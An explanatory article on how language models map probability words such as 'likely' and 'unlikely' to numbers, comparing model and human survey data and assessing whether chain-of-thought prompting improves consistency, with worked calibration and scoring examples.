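# Does chain-of-thought prompting make language models' verbal and numerical uncertainty more consistent and more human?

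## What does it mean for a model's words and numbers to agree?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can express uncertainty with a probability word (a word or phrase such as "likely", "unlikely" or "almost certain") or with a number, such as "80%". People do the same, and doctors, statisticians and intelligence analysts have studied how the two forms relate since at least the 1960s. The question has to be studied again for language models because a model's usage may differ from its readers' and may change from one query to the next. Researchers have therefore tested whether chain-of-thought prompting, which instructs a model to write out its reasoning before answering, brings the words and numbers closer together. "Closer together" can mean several things, and a model may improve on one of them but not the others.

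Kejriwal (2026), in *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, describes an AI assistant that tells a doctor a side effect is "unlikely", when the probability the model means by the word is much higher than the one the doctor infers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 200 patients who took a drug developed a headache. A model receives the trial report, estimates the risk for the next patient at 25%, and writes that a headache is "unlikely". The word is defensible, because Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, his 1964 essay on the language of CIA estimates, told readers that "unlikely" meant about one chance in four. But the doctor may well think of a lower number. O'Brien, in *Words or numbers?*, a 1989 study, asked general practitioners what percentage they would attach to various words when telling a patient about headache as a side effect, and their median for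 "unlikely" was 13%. A doctor who read the word that way would take the risk to be about half what the trial found, even though the model's estimate matched the trial.

Here the model estimates a probability (25%) from the evidence (50 of 200) and expresses it as a word ("unlikely"), from which the reader infers a number (13%). The model can miscount or choose a word that does not fit its estimate, and the reader can infer a number that differs from the model's estimate.

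The model's estimate is the hardest of these to observe. Researchers can ask the model for a number, calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens (the word fragments it builds text from), or repeat the question many times and see how much the answers vary. These methods can give different results. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 80 models, treats token probabilities, stated numbers and stated words as three separate measures of uncertainty.

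### Four comparisons

Comparing a model's estimate with the evidence requires a question whose answer the evidence largely determines. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) wrote such questions for GPT-4 in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. One lists the heights of 20 specimens and asks how likely it is that another specimen from the same population will measure below 99. Twelve of the 20 heights are below 99, so a sensible estimate is around 60%. But the model has to answer with one of five phrases, running from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", so the question tests both the estimate and the choice of phrase. A bad answer could come from miscounting the heights or from choosing an odd phrase for a good estimate. Even a model that counts correctly could reasonably describe 60% as either "likely" or "maybe".

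Comparing a model's words with its own numbers measures its internal consistency. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, do this with a round trip. They give the model a number $x$ and ask for a word that describes it. Then, in a separate query, they ask what number that word stands for and get back $\hat{x}$. The round-trip error is $|x - \hat{x}|$. If the model describes 25 as "unlikely" and then gives 15 for "unlikely", the error is 10 points. Some error is unavoidable because a few words have to cover a hundred numbers. Researchers can also ask for both a word and a number about the same answer and check whether the two agree.

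The comparisons above leave out how people interpret the words. To find out whether a model's "unlikely" means what people mean by "unlikely", we also need the numbers that people assign to probability words in surveys.

Finally, comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy requires many answers. A single correct answer given with 90% confidence does not show whether 90% was the right figure. If the model gives 90% confidence to each of a thousand answers and 600 are right, the figure was far too high.

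A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the headache case, the model matched the evidence, and its round-trip error is zero if it translates "unlikely" back into 25%, but its answer still misinformed the doctor. Petridis and colleagues point out that a model with perfectly calibrated internal probabilities could mislead people through its choice of words alone. A model might also interpret "unlikely" exactly as O'Brien's doctors did, but misread the trial as showing a 13% risk and convey that wrong figure accurately. And a model that answers "likely, 70%" to every question is consistent, but its answers are useless because they don't depend on the question.

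### Where the human numbers come from

Research on how people use probability words owes a good deal to a misunderstanding in 1951. That March, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states as a "serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff had understood much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

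Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a chart that tied five phrases to ranges. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and the scale ran down to "almost certainly not" at 7%. By Kent's own account, he and Foster chose these figures as a proposal for how analysts ought to write, though Tang and colleagues describe them as survey results. Another CIA author, Wark, did conduct a survey, collecting answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*.

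Two later sources matter most for the research on language models. In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) tabulated averages from 20 studies covering 52 expressions. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, even though the people, instructions and contexts differed. For *Perception of Probability Words* (University of Illinois, 2019), Fagen-Ulmschneider ran a much smaller survey, asking 123 people about 17 phrases. He recruited them through social media, and most were undergraduates.

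| Source | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | "Possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, proposed meaning | about 25% | about 75% | no odds at all |
| Wark, analysts' most frequent answer | 20% | 70% | 50% (for "possibly") |
| O'Brien, median of 52 doctors (middle half) | 13% (10–20%) | 70% (60–80%) | 25% (20–40%) |
| University of Illinois, median of 123 people (middle half) | 20% (10–30%) | 70% (65–75%) | not in the survey |

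All three surveys put "likely" at 70%, but the choice of benchmark matters for "unlikely". A model that answers 20% matches the undergraduates exactly but is 7 points above the doctors. Small gaps deserve some caution, since about 86% of the answers in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey were multiples of 5.

Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" as the exception to their finding of stable averages, because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. Wark found a significant range of 10 to 80% for "possibly". Kent had already described two uses of the word. In the strict use, which he preferred, "possible" covers everything between certain and impossible and carries no odds. In ordinary speech, it often means a lowish probability, below 40 or 30 or 20%. Someone who holds to the strict use but has to give a number will plausibly choose one near the middle of the scale. Wark's scoring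 rule had the same effect, because he recorded ranges as their mean, so Kent's own range of 10 to 90 would have counted as 50.

Petridis and colleagues take a human mean of about 37% for "possible" from Mosteller and Youtz, and they report that some people answer near 0% and others near 50%. The mean falls between these two groups and may describe hardly anyone in either, so a model's distance from 37% is a poor measure of how human its use of "possible" is.

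People are not fully consistent either. *CAPphrase*, a dataset Kucharski released in 2026, contains the answers of more than 5,000 people who took an online quiz on 19 probability phrases. They gave a percentage for each phrase and, for pairs of phrases, picked the one that conveyed the higher probability. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, his post on the results, Kucharski reports that people's choices between phrases sometimes conflicted with their percentages, and that some people reversed their choice when the same pair came up again. A model that became perfectly consistent would therefore become less like these people in that respect.

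### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% should be right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $B$ groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

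$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average stated confidence. Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
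| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points |
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09. On average, confidence and accuracy are 9 percentage points apart. The formula uses absolute differences, so a model could have an ECE of 0.09 because it is too confident, as this one is, or because it is too cautious.

Users also care about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration does not measure this. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

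The model in the table has an AUROC of about 0.67. If it gave the same 100 answers, 69 of them correct, but attached a confidence of 69% to every one, its ECE would improve to zero while its AUROC would drop to 0.5. A user could not tell from the confidence scores which answers to double-check. This is an extreme case, but the two measures also diverge in practice. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* reports that good calibration does not guarantee a good ranking of errors.

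Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, also object that calibration alone does not rule out trivially incoherent estimators. A model that gives 69% to every claim would also give 69% to the claim's negation, so the two probabilities would add up to 138%. On a test set in which 69% of the claims were true, the model would still be perfectly calibrated.

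To calculate ECE for verbal confidence, researchers must first assign a probability to each expression, such as "likely". If a model's "likely" answers are right 80% of the time, they look underconfident when researchers translate the word as 70% and perfectly calibrated when they translate it as 80%. AUROC depends less on this choice because it uses only the order of the words, from least to most confident.

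### Three places for the reasoning

A prompt for the headache question could read: "In a trial, 50 of 200 patients developed a headache. How likely is a headache for the next patient? Answer with one word or phrase." A chain-of-thought version would add: "First work out the share of patients affected, step by step. Then choose the word or phrase that fits it." The model would then write something like "50 out of 200 is 25%" before answering "unlikely". A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the written 25% can influence the word that follows.

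*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) named and popularized chain-of-thought prompting, and reported gains on tasks such as mathematical word problems. Answers to those problems are either right or wrong, while the correctness of a probability word depends partly on how other people use it.

An explanation written after the answer can look much like reasoning written before it. But the model has already written "unlikely" when it starts to explain, so the explanation cannot have produced that word. In the 2022 experiments, reasoning placed after the answer left performance at about the baseline. A prompt that asks for an answer "with your reasoning" may produce either order, so one has to check the output to see which came first.

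Reasoning models are trained to generate a long reasoning text before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Telling such a model to reply with only a single number may shorten the visible reply while the model still reasons in text the user never sees. An experiment that compares a "direct" prompt with a step-by-step prompt on a reasoning model may therefore measure only the effect of additional reasoning.

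## How far do models and people differ on probability words?

Published estimates of how far models and people differ on probability words range from a few percentage points to more than sixty, partly because researchers have set the models different tasks. Some gave a model a sentence containing a probability word and asked for a number, which tests how the model interprets the word. Others had models answer exam questions in hedged language and checked how often the answers containing each probability word were right, which tests how models use the words.

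### Seventeen phrases in short sentences

Tang and colleagues put the 17 phrases from the University of Illinois survey into 15 short sentences. For example, given "They will probably launch before us", the model had to estimate the probability that "they" would launch first. The prompt asked for a short answer, as a number between 0 and 1. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two small Llama models from Meta, and ERNIE-4.0, which Baidu trained mainly on Chinese text. They compared each model's numbers for each phrase with the survey answers.

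In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 phrases and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, and its medians for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance" were each 10 points away. Its medians for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even" matched the human medians. The Llama models were often further from people than the GPT models. GPT-3.5 was generally closer to people than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was better at most language tasks.

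The study appeared in *npj Complexity* in 2026. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Fortune's reprint of his article on the study, Kejriwal (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader takes it to mean 65%. People's median for "likely" in the survey was 70%. Tang and colleagues do not say which way GPT-4 differed, but their rank statistics imply that it gave higher numbers than people did, which would put its median at about 85%. Kejriwal also writes that models agree with people on "impossible" and diverge sharply on "maybe", but neither word was among the preprint's 17 phrases.

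The count of 12 differing phrases out of 17 overstates the gap for most of them. Tang and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which detects whether one group tends to give higher numbers than another, even if the difference is small. GPT-3.5 counted as different from people on "probable" although the medians were only 5 points apart. People also disagree with each other, so a model whose median for "unlikely" is 10 points off is still within the middle half of the survey answers, but 85% for "likely" is well outside it.

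Tang and colleagues also wrote ten sentences about a person's habits, such as ordering the same dish at a restaurant, each with a "he" version and a "she" version. The GPT models' numbers for these sentences varied little, and for some phrases, such as "highly likely", they were all the same. Kejriwal reports that the estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". But the preprint's direct comparison of "he" with "she" found no significant difference at the usual 5% level for any phrase. "Probably" came closest to a significant difference, and its medians were identical. The narrow spread may have nothing to do with gender, since the gender-neutral sentences covered different topics, from museum crowds to a military airfield.

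Switching the prompt to Chinese had larger effects. GPT-4's median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. For GPT-3.5, "we doubt" moved by 65 points, which comes close to reversing its meaning. Translation may be the cause, since a common Chinese word for "doubt" can also mean "suspect". ERNIE-4.0, which received only Chinese prompts, differed significantly from the survey on 12 phrases, including "we doubt", where it was also 40 points away. However, the survey phrases were in English, so these results don't show whether the models understand the Chinese words as Chinese speakers do. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* that differences in meaning between the two languages may be enough to explain the shift.

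This experiment had no chain-of-thought condition. The English prompt asked for a short answer, and the Chinese prompt told the model to leave out intermediate reasoning. Tang and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting in a separate experiment on choosing words to describe data.

### The same questions for people and models

Belem and colleagues ran their own survey, putting the same kind of question to 94 people and ten models. Each sentence used one of 14 expressions, such as "likely" or "doubtful", to describe how probable a named speaker thought something was, for example that her boss owned a blue car. The person or model gave the probability from the speaker's point of view, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. They couldn't know whether the boss owned a blue car, so they had to base their answers on the expression alone. Tang and colleagues had instead asked the model how probable it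 considered the event itself.

Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the chance that it would match a randomly chosen person's answer. If 30% of people gave 20 for "unlikely", an answer of 20 would score 30%. People disagree so much that always giving the most popular answer would score only 27.6% on average. Individual people scored 17.6%, and seven of the ten models did significantly better. The table shows a selection. The error column gives the distance between the average number given for an expression and people's average, and the last column comes from a second experiment, which used trivia statements.

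| | Match with a random person | Average error | Match, trivia statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.1 points | 21.3% |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 points | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 23.6% | 5.6 points | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.7% | 6.8 points | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.6 points | 15.2% |
| Individual people | 17.6% | 8.9 points | 16.7% |
| OLMo (7B) | 11.1% | 21.4 points | 7.6% |

The score rewards the most common answer, and most people give some idiosyncratic answers, so scoring higher than individual people doesn't make a model more human than they are. The models' numbers also varied far less than people's. For some models, including GPT-4, the middle half of the answers spanned a range up to 13 times narrower than people's. Such a model is therefore a decent guide to what a typical reader will understand by "unlikely", but a poor guide to how much readers differ.

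GPT-4's average error of 4.6 points can be consistent with the 10- and 15-point gaps that Tang and colleagues reported, because the 4.6 is an average over 14 expressions, while their larger gaps concern particular words. A model can also differ from people by a statistically significant amount and still be closer to the human average than a typical person is. The two groups may have tested different versions of GPT-4, too.

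Neither human sample represents readers in general. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their student sample may not reflect the wider population, and Belem and colleagues recruited online from people in the United States whose first language was English. O'Brien's doctors and the undergraduates differed by 7 points on "unlikely", so a different group of readers could change the result for some words by more than GPT-4's average error. Belem and colleagues ran their models between April and June 2024, and Tang and colleagues' preprint is from May of that year. All of these models are several generations old by late 2026, and the gaps may be larger or smaller for current ones.

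### The effect of the model's own beliefs

The model's close match with people depended on statements it could not check. For their second experiment, Belem and colleagues turned 30 easy trivia questions into pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of the Mona Lisa and the false one names Tintoretto. Whether a statement is true should not affect the answer. A speaker who thinks it "likely" that Tintoretto painted the Mona Lisa is wrong, but her probability is still around 70%.

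The six models with the best scores gave numbers that averaged 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. Every model also matched people less often on these trivia statements than on the neutral ones. The average drop was 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 points for people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o matched a random person more often than individuals did on the neutral statements, but less often on trivia.

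GPT-4's average error fell from 4.6 to 3.8 points, but it matched people less often. The error measure averages over all the statements with a given word before comparing with people, so a number that is too high for a true statement can cancel out one that is too low for a false statement. A model could have a nearly perfect average for "likely" and still give numbers that differ from people's in most individual sentences.

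The effect varied widely across words. Belem and colleagues report a gap of 49.5 points between true and false statements for "possible", compared with an average of 5.7 points for "uncertain". People also disagree about what "possible" means, and such a loose meaning leaves more room for the model's own estimate of whether the statement is true to influence its answer.

Belem and colleagues checked the result in two ways. They repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions, and nine of the ten models again gave significantly higher numbers for true statements, by 5.9 to 17.3 points. They also used the probabilities that three OpenAI models assigned to all their leading answers, instead of only the top one, and found gaps of 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for GPT-3.5.

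What a model learned in training can also affect how it expresses uncertainty when it writes. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines to two passages with the same structure. In the first, scientists believed it "probable" that human activities were the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. In the second, they believed it "probable" that early vaccination raised the chances of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that the study suggested a "possible link". The weaker headline may be better for readers, since the vaccine claim is false. But if what a model learned in training is out of date or wrong, it would weaken a sound new finding in the same way.

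This complicates the word-to-number results of Tang and colleagues, who asked for the model's own estimate of the event. Some of their longer sentences concern a faked moon landing or a fall in global temperatures over the coming decades, and a low number for these could reflect the model's knowledge as easily as its understanding of "likely". Their counts of 11 and 12 phrases come from the short sentences, where most models would have no strong prior belief, so this problem affects those counts less. Petridis and colleagues summarize Belem and colleagues as finding that models map words to numbers broadly as people do, but that the models' prior beliefs distort the mapping.

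### Interpreting a word and using one

According to Belem and colleagues, GPT-4o's interpretations were within 6 points of people's on average. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report much larger gaps for GPT-4o. They put "very likely" at 36% for the model and 85% for people, and "likely" at 0% and 66%.

The human figures come from a table of 115 phrases that Duan and colleagues compiled from psychological studies going back to 1967, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The studies used different scales, so the compilers had to convert ranges and seven-point ratings into probabilities. The table has some oddities, such as a lower value for "absolutely certain" (92%) than for "certain" (96%), probably because different people rated them in different studies. But the values for common words, such as 20% for "unlikely", are close to those in other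 surveys, so flaws in the human data do not explain a gap of 50 points.

The explanation lies on the model side. Duan and colleagues took seven models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and had them answer questions from six collections covering mathematics, medicine, science, everyday physical reasoning and trivia. The prompt supplied a list of uncertainty phrases and told the model to work some of them into a conversational answer. The researchers then looked for the set of values that best predicted which answers were correct. In their method, which they call VOCAL, each phrase $i$ gets a value $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and the confidence of an answer $y$ with $N_y$ phrases is their average:

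$$c_y = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i=1}^{N_y} c_i$$

The fitting procedure raises the values of phrases that appear in correct answers and lowers those of phrases that appear in wrong ones. It also pulls the values of similar phrases together. Without that adjustment, a phrase that appears on its own in ten answers, seven of them correct, would end up at about 70%.

The 36% for "very likely" is therefore closer to a measure of how often the model is right than of what it takes the phrase to mean. Suppose a model interprets "very likely" as 85%, as people do, but attaches it to answers that are right only 36% of the time. It would do well on the task Belem and colleagues set, but VOCAL would still assign the phrase 36%. The model would be overconfident in its answers, and understanding the phrase better would not correct that.

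The fitted values also appear too unstable to support strong claims about single words. The table compares the human values with some of the fitted ones. SciQ is a set of science exam questions, MedQA is a set of medical licensing exam questions, and a dash means the phrase has no entry.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, SciQ | GPT-3.5, SciQ | GPT-3.5, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% | 88% | – |
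| "very likely" | 85% | 36% | – | – |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% | – | 99.7% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% | 72% | 91% |
| "not completely confident" | – | – | 76% | 0.3% |

On the medical questions, GPT-3.5's value for "likely" is 99.7% and its value for "highly likely" is 0.8%, but this is poor evidence that the model treats "highly likely" as the weaker phrase. GPT-4o's values on SciQ also call for caution. Eight phrases, including "very likely", have exactly the same value, 0.355, and among them are "because" and "can", which convey little or nothing about confidence. Two more phrases are at 0.645, which is as far above one half as 0.355 is below it. This pattern would arise if the values started at one half and only a few answers moved them, so the low value for "very likely" may rest on very little data.

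Requiring uncertainty phrases in the prompt adds a further difficulty, because a model may then hedge where it otherwise would not. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same correct answer every time it was asked how to make oneself sneeze. When the prompt required uncertainty phrases, it gave that answer again but wrote that it was "not completely confident". Medical questions also often ask for the "most likely" cause, so a model that uses those words may be repeating the question rather than expressing confidence in its answer.

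Duan and colleagues also scored the models' hedges with the human table, without fitting anything, which is a better test of how human the usage is. In seven of eight combinations of model and question set, wording that people would read as confident went with correct answers more often than chance would predict. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics problems, where wrong answers tended to have more confident wording than right ones (AUROC 0.41). So the models' wording was usually related to correctness in the way a human reader would expect, but it was often a weaker signal than the probabilities the models assigned to their own text.

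Most of the disagreement over GPT-4o probably comes from the difference between interpreting a probability word and using one, and much of the rest from the unstable fit. Settling the matter would require testing one version of a model on both tasks with the same phrases, which neither Belem and colleagues nor Duan and colleagues did.

Duan and colleagues' results also don't show whether reasoning changes how a model uses these words, because the study included no version without reasoning for comparison. They label both of their prompts chain-of-thought, and the two differ in that only one asks for uncertainty phrases. Accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems was about the same with either prompt.

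## Does calculating first help a model choose the right word?

Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without reasoning in a second experiment with GPT-4. The model received 20 numbers and chose a word for the chance that the next number would fall within a given interval. When prompted to calculate the probability first, it more often chose the word that the researchers defined as correct. It did not do significantly better on their three other scores, and they concluded that chain-of-thought prompting does little to connect statistics with probability words. The results don't fully support that conclusion, because a model that counts correctly can do worse on one of those scores.

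### The questions and the four scores

The question about the heights of 20 specimens comes from this experiment. Two other scenarios, called Score and Sound, put the same numbers into different stories. The experiment used two lists of numbers, both drawn from bell curves with a mean of 100. The list in the heights example came from a curve with a standard deviation of 10, so most of its numbers lie between 80 and 120. The other list came from a curve with a standard deviation of 40.

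Each question is about an interval defined by a lower cut-off, an upper cut-off or both. For example, the question might be how likely the next specimen is to measure below 99, above 99, or between 99 and some higher value. There are six intervals, and their cut-offs come in five versions that move away from the mean, so the lower cut-off is 99, 96, 93, 89 or 80. The model chooses either from five phrases ("almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not") or from the middle three. Three scenarios, two lists of numbers, six intervals, five cut-off versions and two sets of phrases make 360 prompts.

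For the step-by-step version, Tang and colleagues added the sentence "First compute the associated probability" and asked the model to end with "I choose:" and its final choice, so that the calculation came before the word. They sent all 720 prompts to gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random.

The two prompts may differ less than they appear to, since the model could also calculate under the standard prompt. The step-by-step prompt didn't include a method for calculating the probability or a cutoff between "maybe" and "likely".

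Tang and colleagues scored the answers in four ways:

| Score | What counts as correct | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise consistency | Opposite words for opposite intervals: "likely" with "unlikely", "almost certainly" with "almost certainly not", "maybe" with "maybe" | 180 pairs |
| Monotonicity consistency | Words that never move in the wrong direction as the cut-off moves through its five values | 72 sequences |
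| Empirical consistency | The word that fits the share of the 20 numbers inside the interval | 360 answers |
| Empirical monotonicity consistency | A word that moves up, moves down or stays the same from one cut-off to the next, as the correct word does | 288 steps |

The last two scores need a rule for which phrase fits which share. With five phrases, "almost certainly not" covers everything below 13%, "unlikely" runs from 13% to just under 41%, "maybe" from 41% to 61%, "likely" from above 61% to 92%, and "almost certainly" covers everything higher. With three phrases, "maybe" keeps the same range, "unlikely" covers everything below it, and "likely" covers everything above it.

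### What improved

The step-by-step prompt raised empirical consistency in all three scenarios. Tang and colleagues measure the improvement with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. It was 0.36 for Height, 0.27 for Score and 0.23 for Sound. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

These numbers correspond to improvements of at most about 18, 13 and 12 percentage points, because the standard deviation can't be much more than 0.5 when every answer is either right or wrong. If GPT-4 was right between 20% and 80% of the time, the improvements were at least 14, 11 and 9 points. An improvement of around 10 points would matter to someone who relied on the model to summarize trial results, even if the effect counts as small.

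For each scenario, Tang and colleagues report a paired t-test with 59 degrees of freedom, which would mean they compared 60 pairs of scores. But GPT-4 answered each scenario's 120 questions with both prompts, so the number should be 119. The test itself probably did use all 120 questions, because with 60 right-or-wrong scores and an effect of 0.36, the t-value could not exceed about 3.6, and the reported value for Height is 4.15. The researchers most likely copied the 59 by mistake from their test of pair-wise consistency, which has 60 cases per scenario. The improvements would be significant with either number.

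A more serious limitation is that the three scenarios contain the same numerical questions in different stories, so they are not independent tests. All 360 prompts come from only two lists of 20 numbers. If GPT-4 happened to do well with one of these lists when it calculated first, the improvement would probably appear in all three scenarios. A new set of numbers could produce a larger effect or none.

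The other scores did not improve significantly, but the result for monotonicity consistency is less informative than the rest. This score is based on only 24 sequences per scenario, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. GPT-4's score was also close to perfect with the standard prompt, which left little room for improvement.

That score was misleading, as Tang and colleagues point out. The rule allows repeated words, so a model that ignored the numbers and answered "maybe" at all five cut-offs would pass every sequence, because its answers would never move in the wrong direction. Random guessing would pass only about 6% of them. GPT-4 often gave the same word throughout, so beating chance on this score is weak evidence that a model understands the data.

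Empirical monotonicity consistency was meant to fix this problem, and GPT-4 scored much lower on it. But the fix is only partial, because a model that repeats its answer still gets the point when the correct word is the same at two neighbouring cut-offs.

### Counting correctly can lower the score

Suppose a model follows the step-by-step prompt by counting the heights. It finds that 60% are below 99, which is just inside the range for "maybe", and 40% are above 99, which is just below that range, so the correct word is "unlikely". Both answers score full marks for empirical consistency, but together they fail pair-wise consistency, which requires "maybe" to be paired with another "maybe".

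Now suppose the model instead fits a bell curve to the heights, which have a mean of 98.2 and a standard deviation of about 11.3. The curve puts 53% of the population below 99 and 47% above. Both shares count as "maybe", so the pair passes, but the second answer is now wrong under the rule for empirical consistency, which requires "unlikely". No model could get full marks on both scores for these two questions.

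Tang and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, but their example is enough to calculate how often it occurs. The table shows the results for the five lower cut-offs, using the five-phrase bands.

| Cut-off | Counting: below | Counting: above | Pair passes? | Curve: below | Curve: above | Pair passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 60%, "maybe" | 40%, "unlikely" | no | 53%, "maybe" | 47%, "maybe" | yes |
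| 96 | 40%, "unlikely" | 50%, "maybe" | no | 42%, "maybe" | 58%, "maybe" | yes |
| 93 | 30%, "unlikely" | 65%, "likely" | yes | 32%, "unlikely" | 68%, "likely" | yes |
| 89 | 10%, "almost certainly not" | 80%, "likely" | no | 21%, "unlikely" | 79%, "likely" | yes |
| 80 | 10%, "almost certainly not" | 90%, "likely" | no | 5%, "almost certainly not" | 95%, "almost certainly" | yes |

Exact counting fails at four of the five cut-offs, mainly because the bands are not symmetrical. A symmetrical "maybe" band ending at 61% would start at 39%, but the actual one starts at 41%. At the extremes, "almost certainly not" covers the bottom 13% of the scale and "almost certainly" only the top 8%. These differences are small, but with 20 numbers every share is a multiple of 5%, and the 40/60 and 10/90 splits both fall where the bands don't mirror each other. Some heights also equal a cut-off exactly and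 belong to neither interval, so the shares for 96, 93 and 89 don't add up to 100%. With symmetrical bands, counting would pass at every cut-off except 89.

Extending the calculation to all four scores gives a strange ranking. The last column is for a model that always answers "maybe", regardless of the numbers.

| Score | Exact counting | Fitted curve | Always "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-wise consistency | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
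| Monotonicity consistency | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Empirical consistency | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empirical monotonicity consistency | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The fitted curve is a reasonable way to estimate these probabilities. According to the prompt, the specimens come from an unknown population, and a share of 60% in a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 11 points. In the distribution that generated the numbers, 46% of values fall below 99, so the fitted estimate of 53% is closer than the counted 60%. But on empirical monotonicity consistency, the fitted curve does worse than always answering "maybe".

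If the step-by-step prompt turned GPT-4's rough impressions into exact counts, its empirical consistency should have gone up, but its pair-wise consistency could easily have stayed the same or dropped. Better arithmetic could therefore have produced the pair-wise results, though Tang and colleagues took the "little, or even negative" improvement as a sign that this task differs from those where chain-of-thought prompting works well.

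However, the conflict between the scores can't explain everything. Exact counting would give a perfect score for empirical monotonicity consistency, but that score didn't improve significantly either, even with 96 steps per scenario. So GPT-4 can't have switched to exact counting on most of the questions and then chosen the right word. It may have miscounted, chosen words that didn't fit its own calculation, or sometimes estimated the probability in another way, such as with a curve.

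Another comparison suggests that GPT-4 often did not count exactly. Its pair-wise consistency was much better with five phrases to choose from than with three (d = 0.67). The test's degrees of freedom imply that it combines the answers to both prompts. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model may have distinguished less clearly between the three phrases. Exact counting would have the opposite effect in the heights example, since it passes at three of the five cut-offs with three phrases but at only one with five.

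This arithmetic covers ten numerical questions, or 30 of the 360 prompts when the other two scenarios are included. The scores could look better with different intervals or the wider list of numbers. Reading GPT-4's written calculations would be the direct way to find out what went wrong.

### Which word is correct for 10%?

Empirical consistency is the only score that improved, and it depends entirely on the bands, which Tang and colleagues describe only as the ranges "associated previously" with each word. They also say that all the phrases appeared in their first experiment, but "maybe" and "almost certainly not" were not among the 17 survey phrases in that experiment.

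Some of the limits resemble those in the scale Kent proposed for intelligence analysts. In the version on the University of Illinois page, his "almost certainly not" ends at 12%, "probably not" at 40% and "chances about even" at 60%. Tang and colleagues' bands for "almost certainly not", "unlikely" and "maybe" end one point higher, at 13%, 41% and 61%. They may have adapted Kent's scale, but this doesn't explain the 92% limit, because his "almost certain" starts at 87%.

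The bands differ from the survey in places that affect the scores. At the two lowest cut-offs in the heights example, 10% of the specimens are below the line, and the only correct answer is "almost certainly not". But in the University of Illinois survey, the middle half of the answers for "unlikely" runs from 10% to 30%, and the median for "little chance" is 10%. A model that calculated 10% and wrote "unlikely" would score zero, even though its calculation was right and many readers would have understood the word correctly.

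The same happens at high probabilities. Under the bands, the correct word for 90% is "likely", although people's median for "likely" was 70%. The middle half of the survey answers for "almost certain" started at 90%, so a model that chose "almost certainly" would agree with a fair number of people but be marked wrong.

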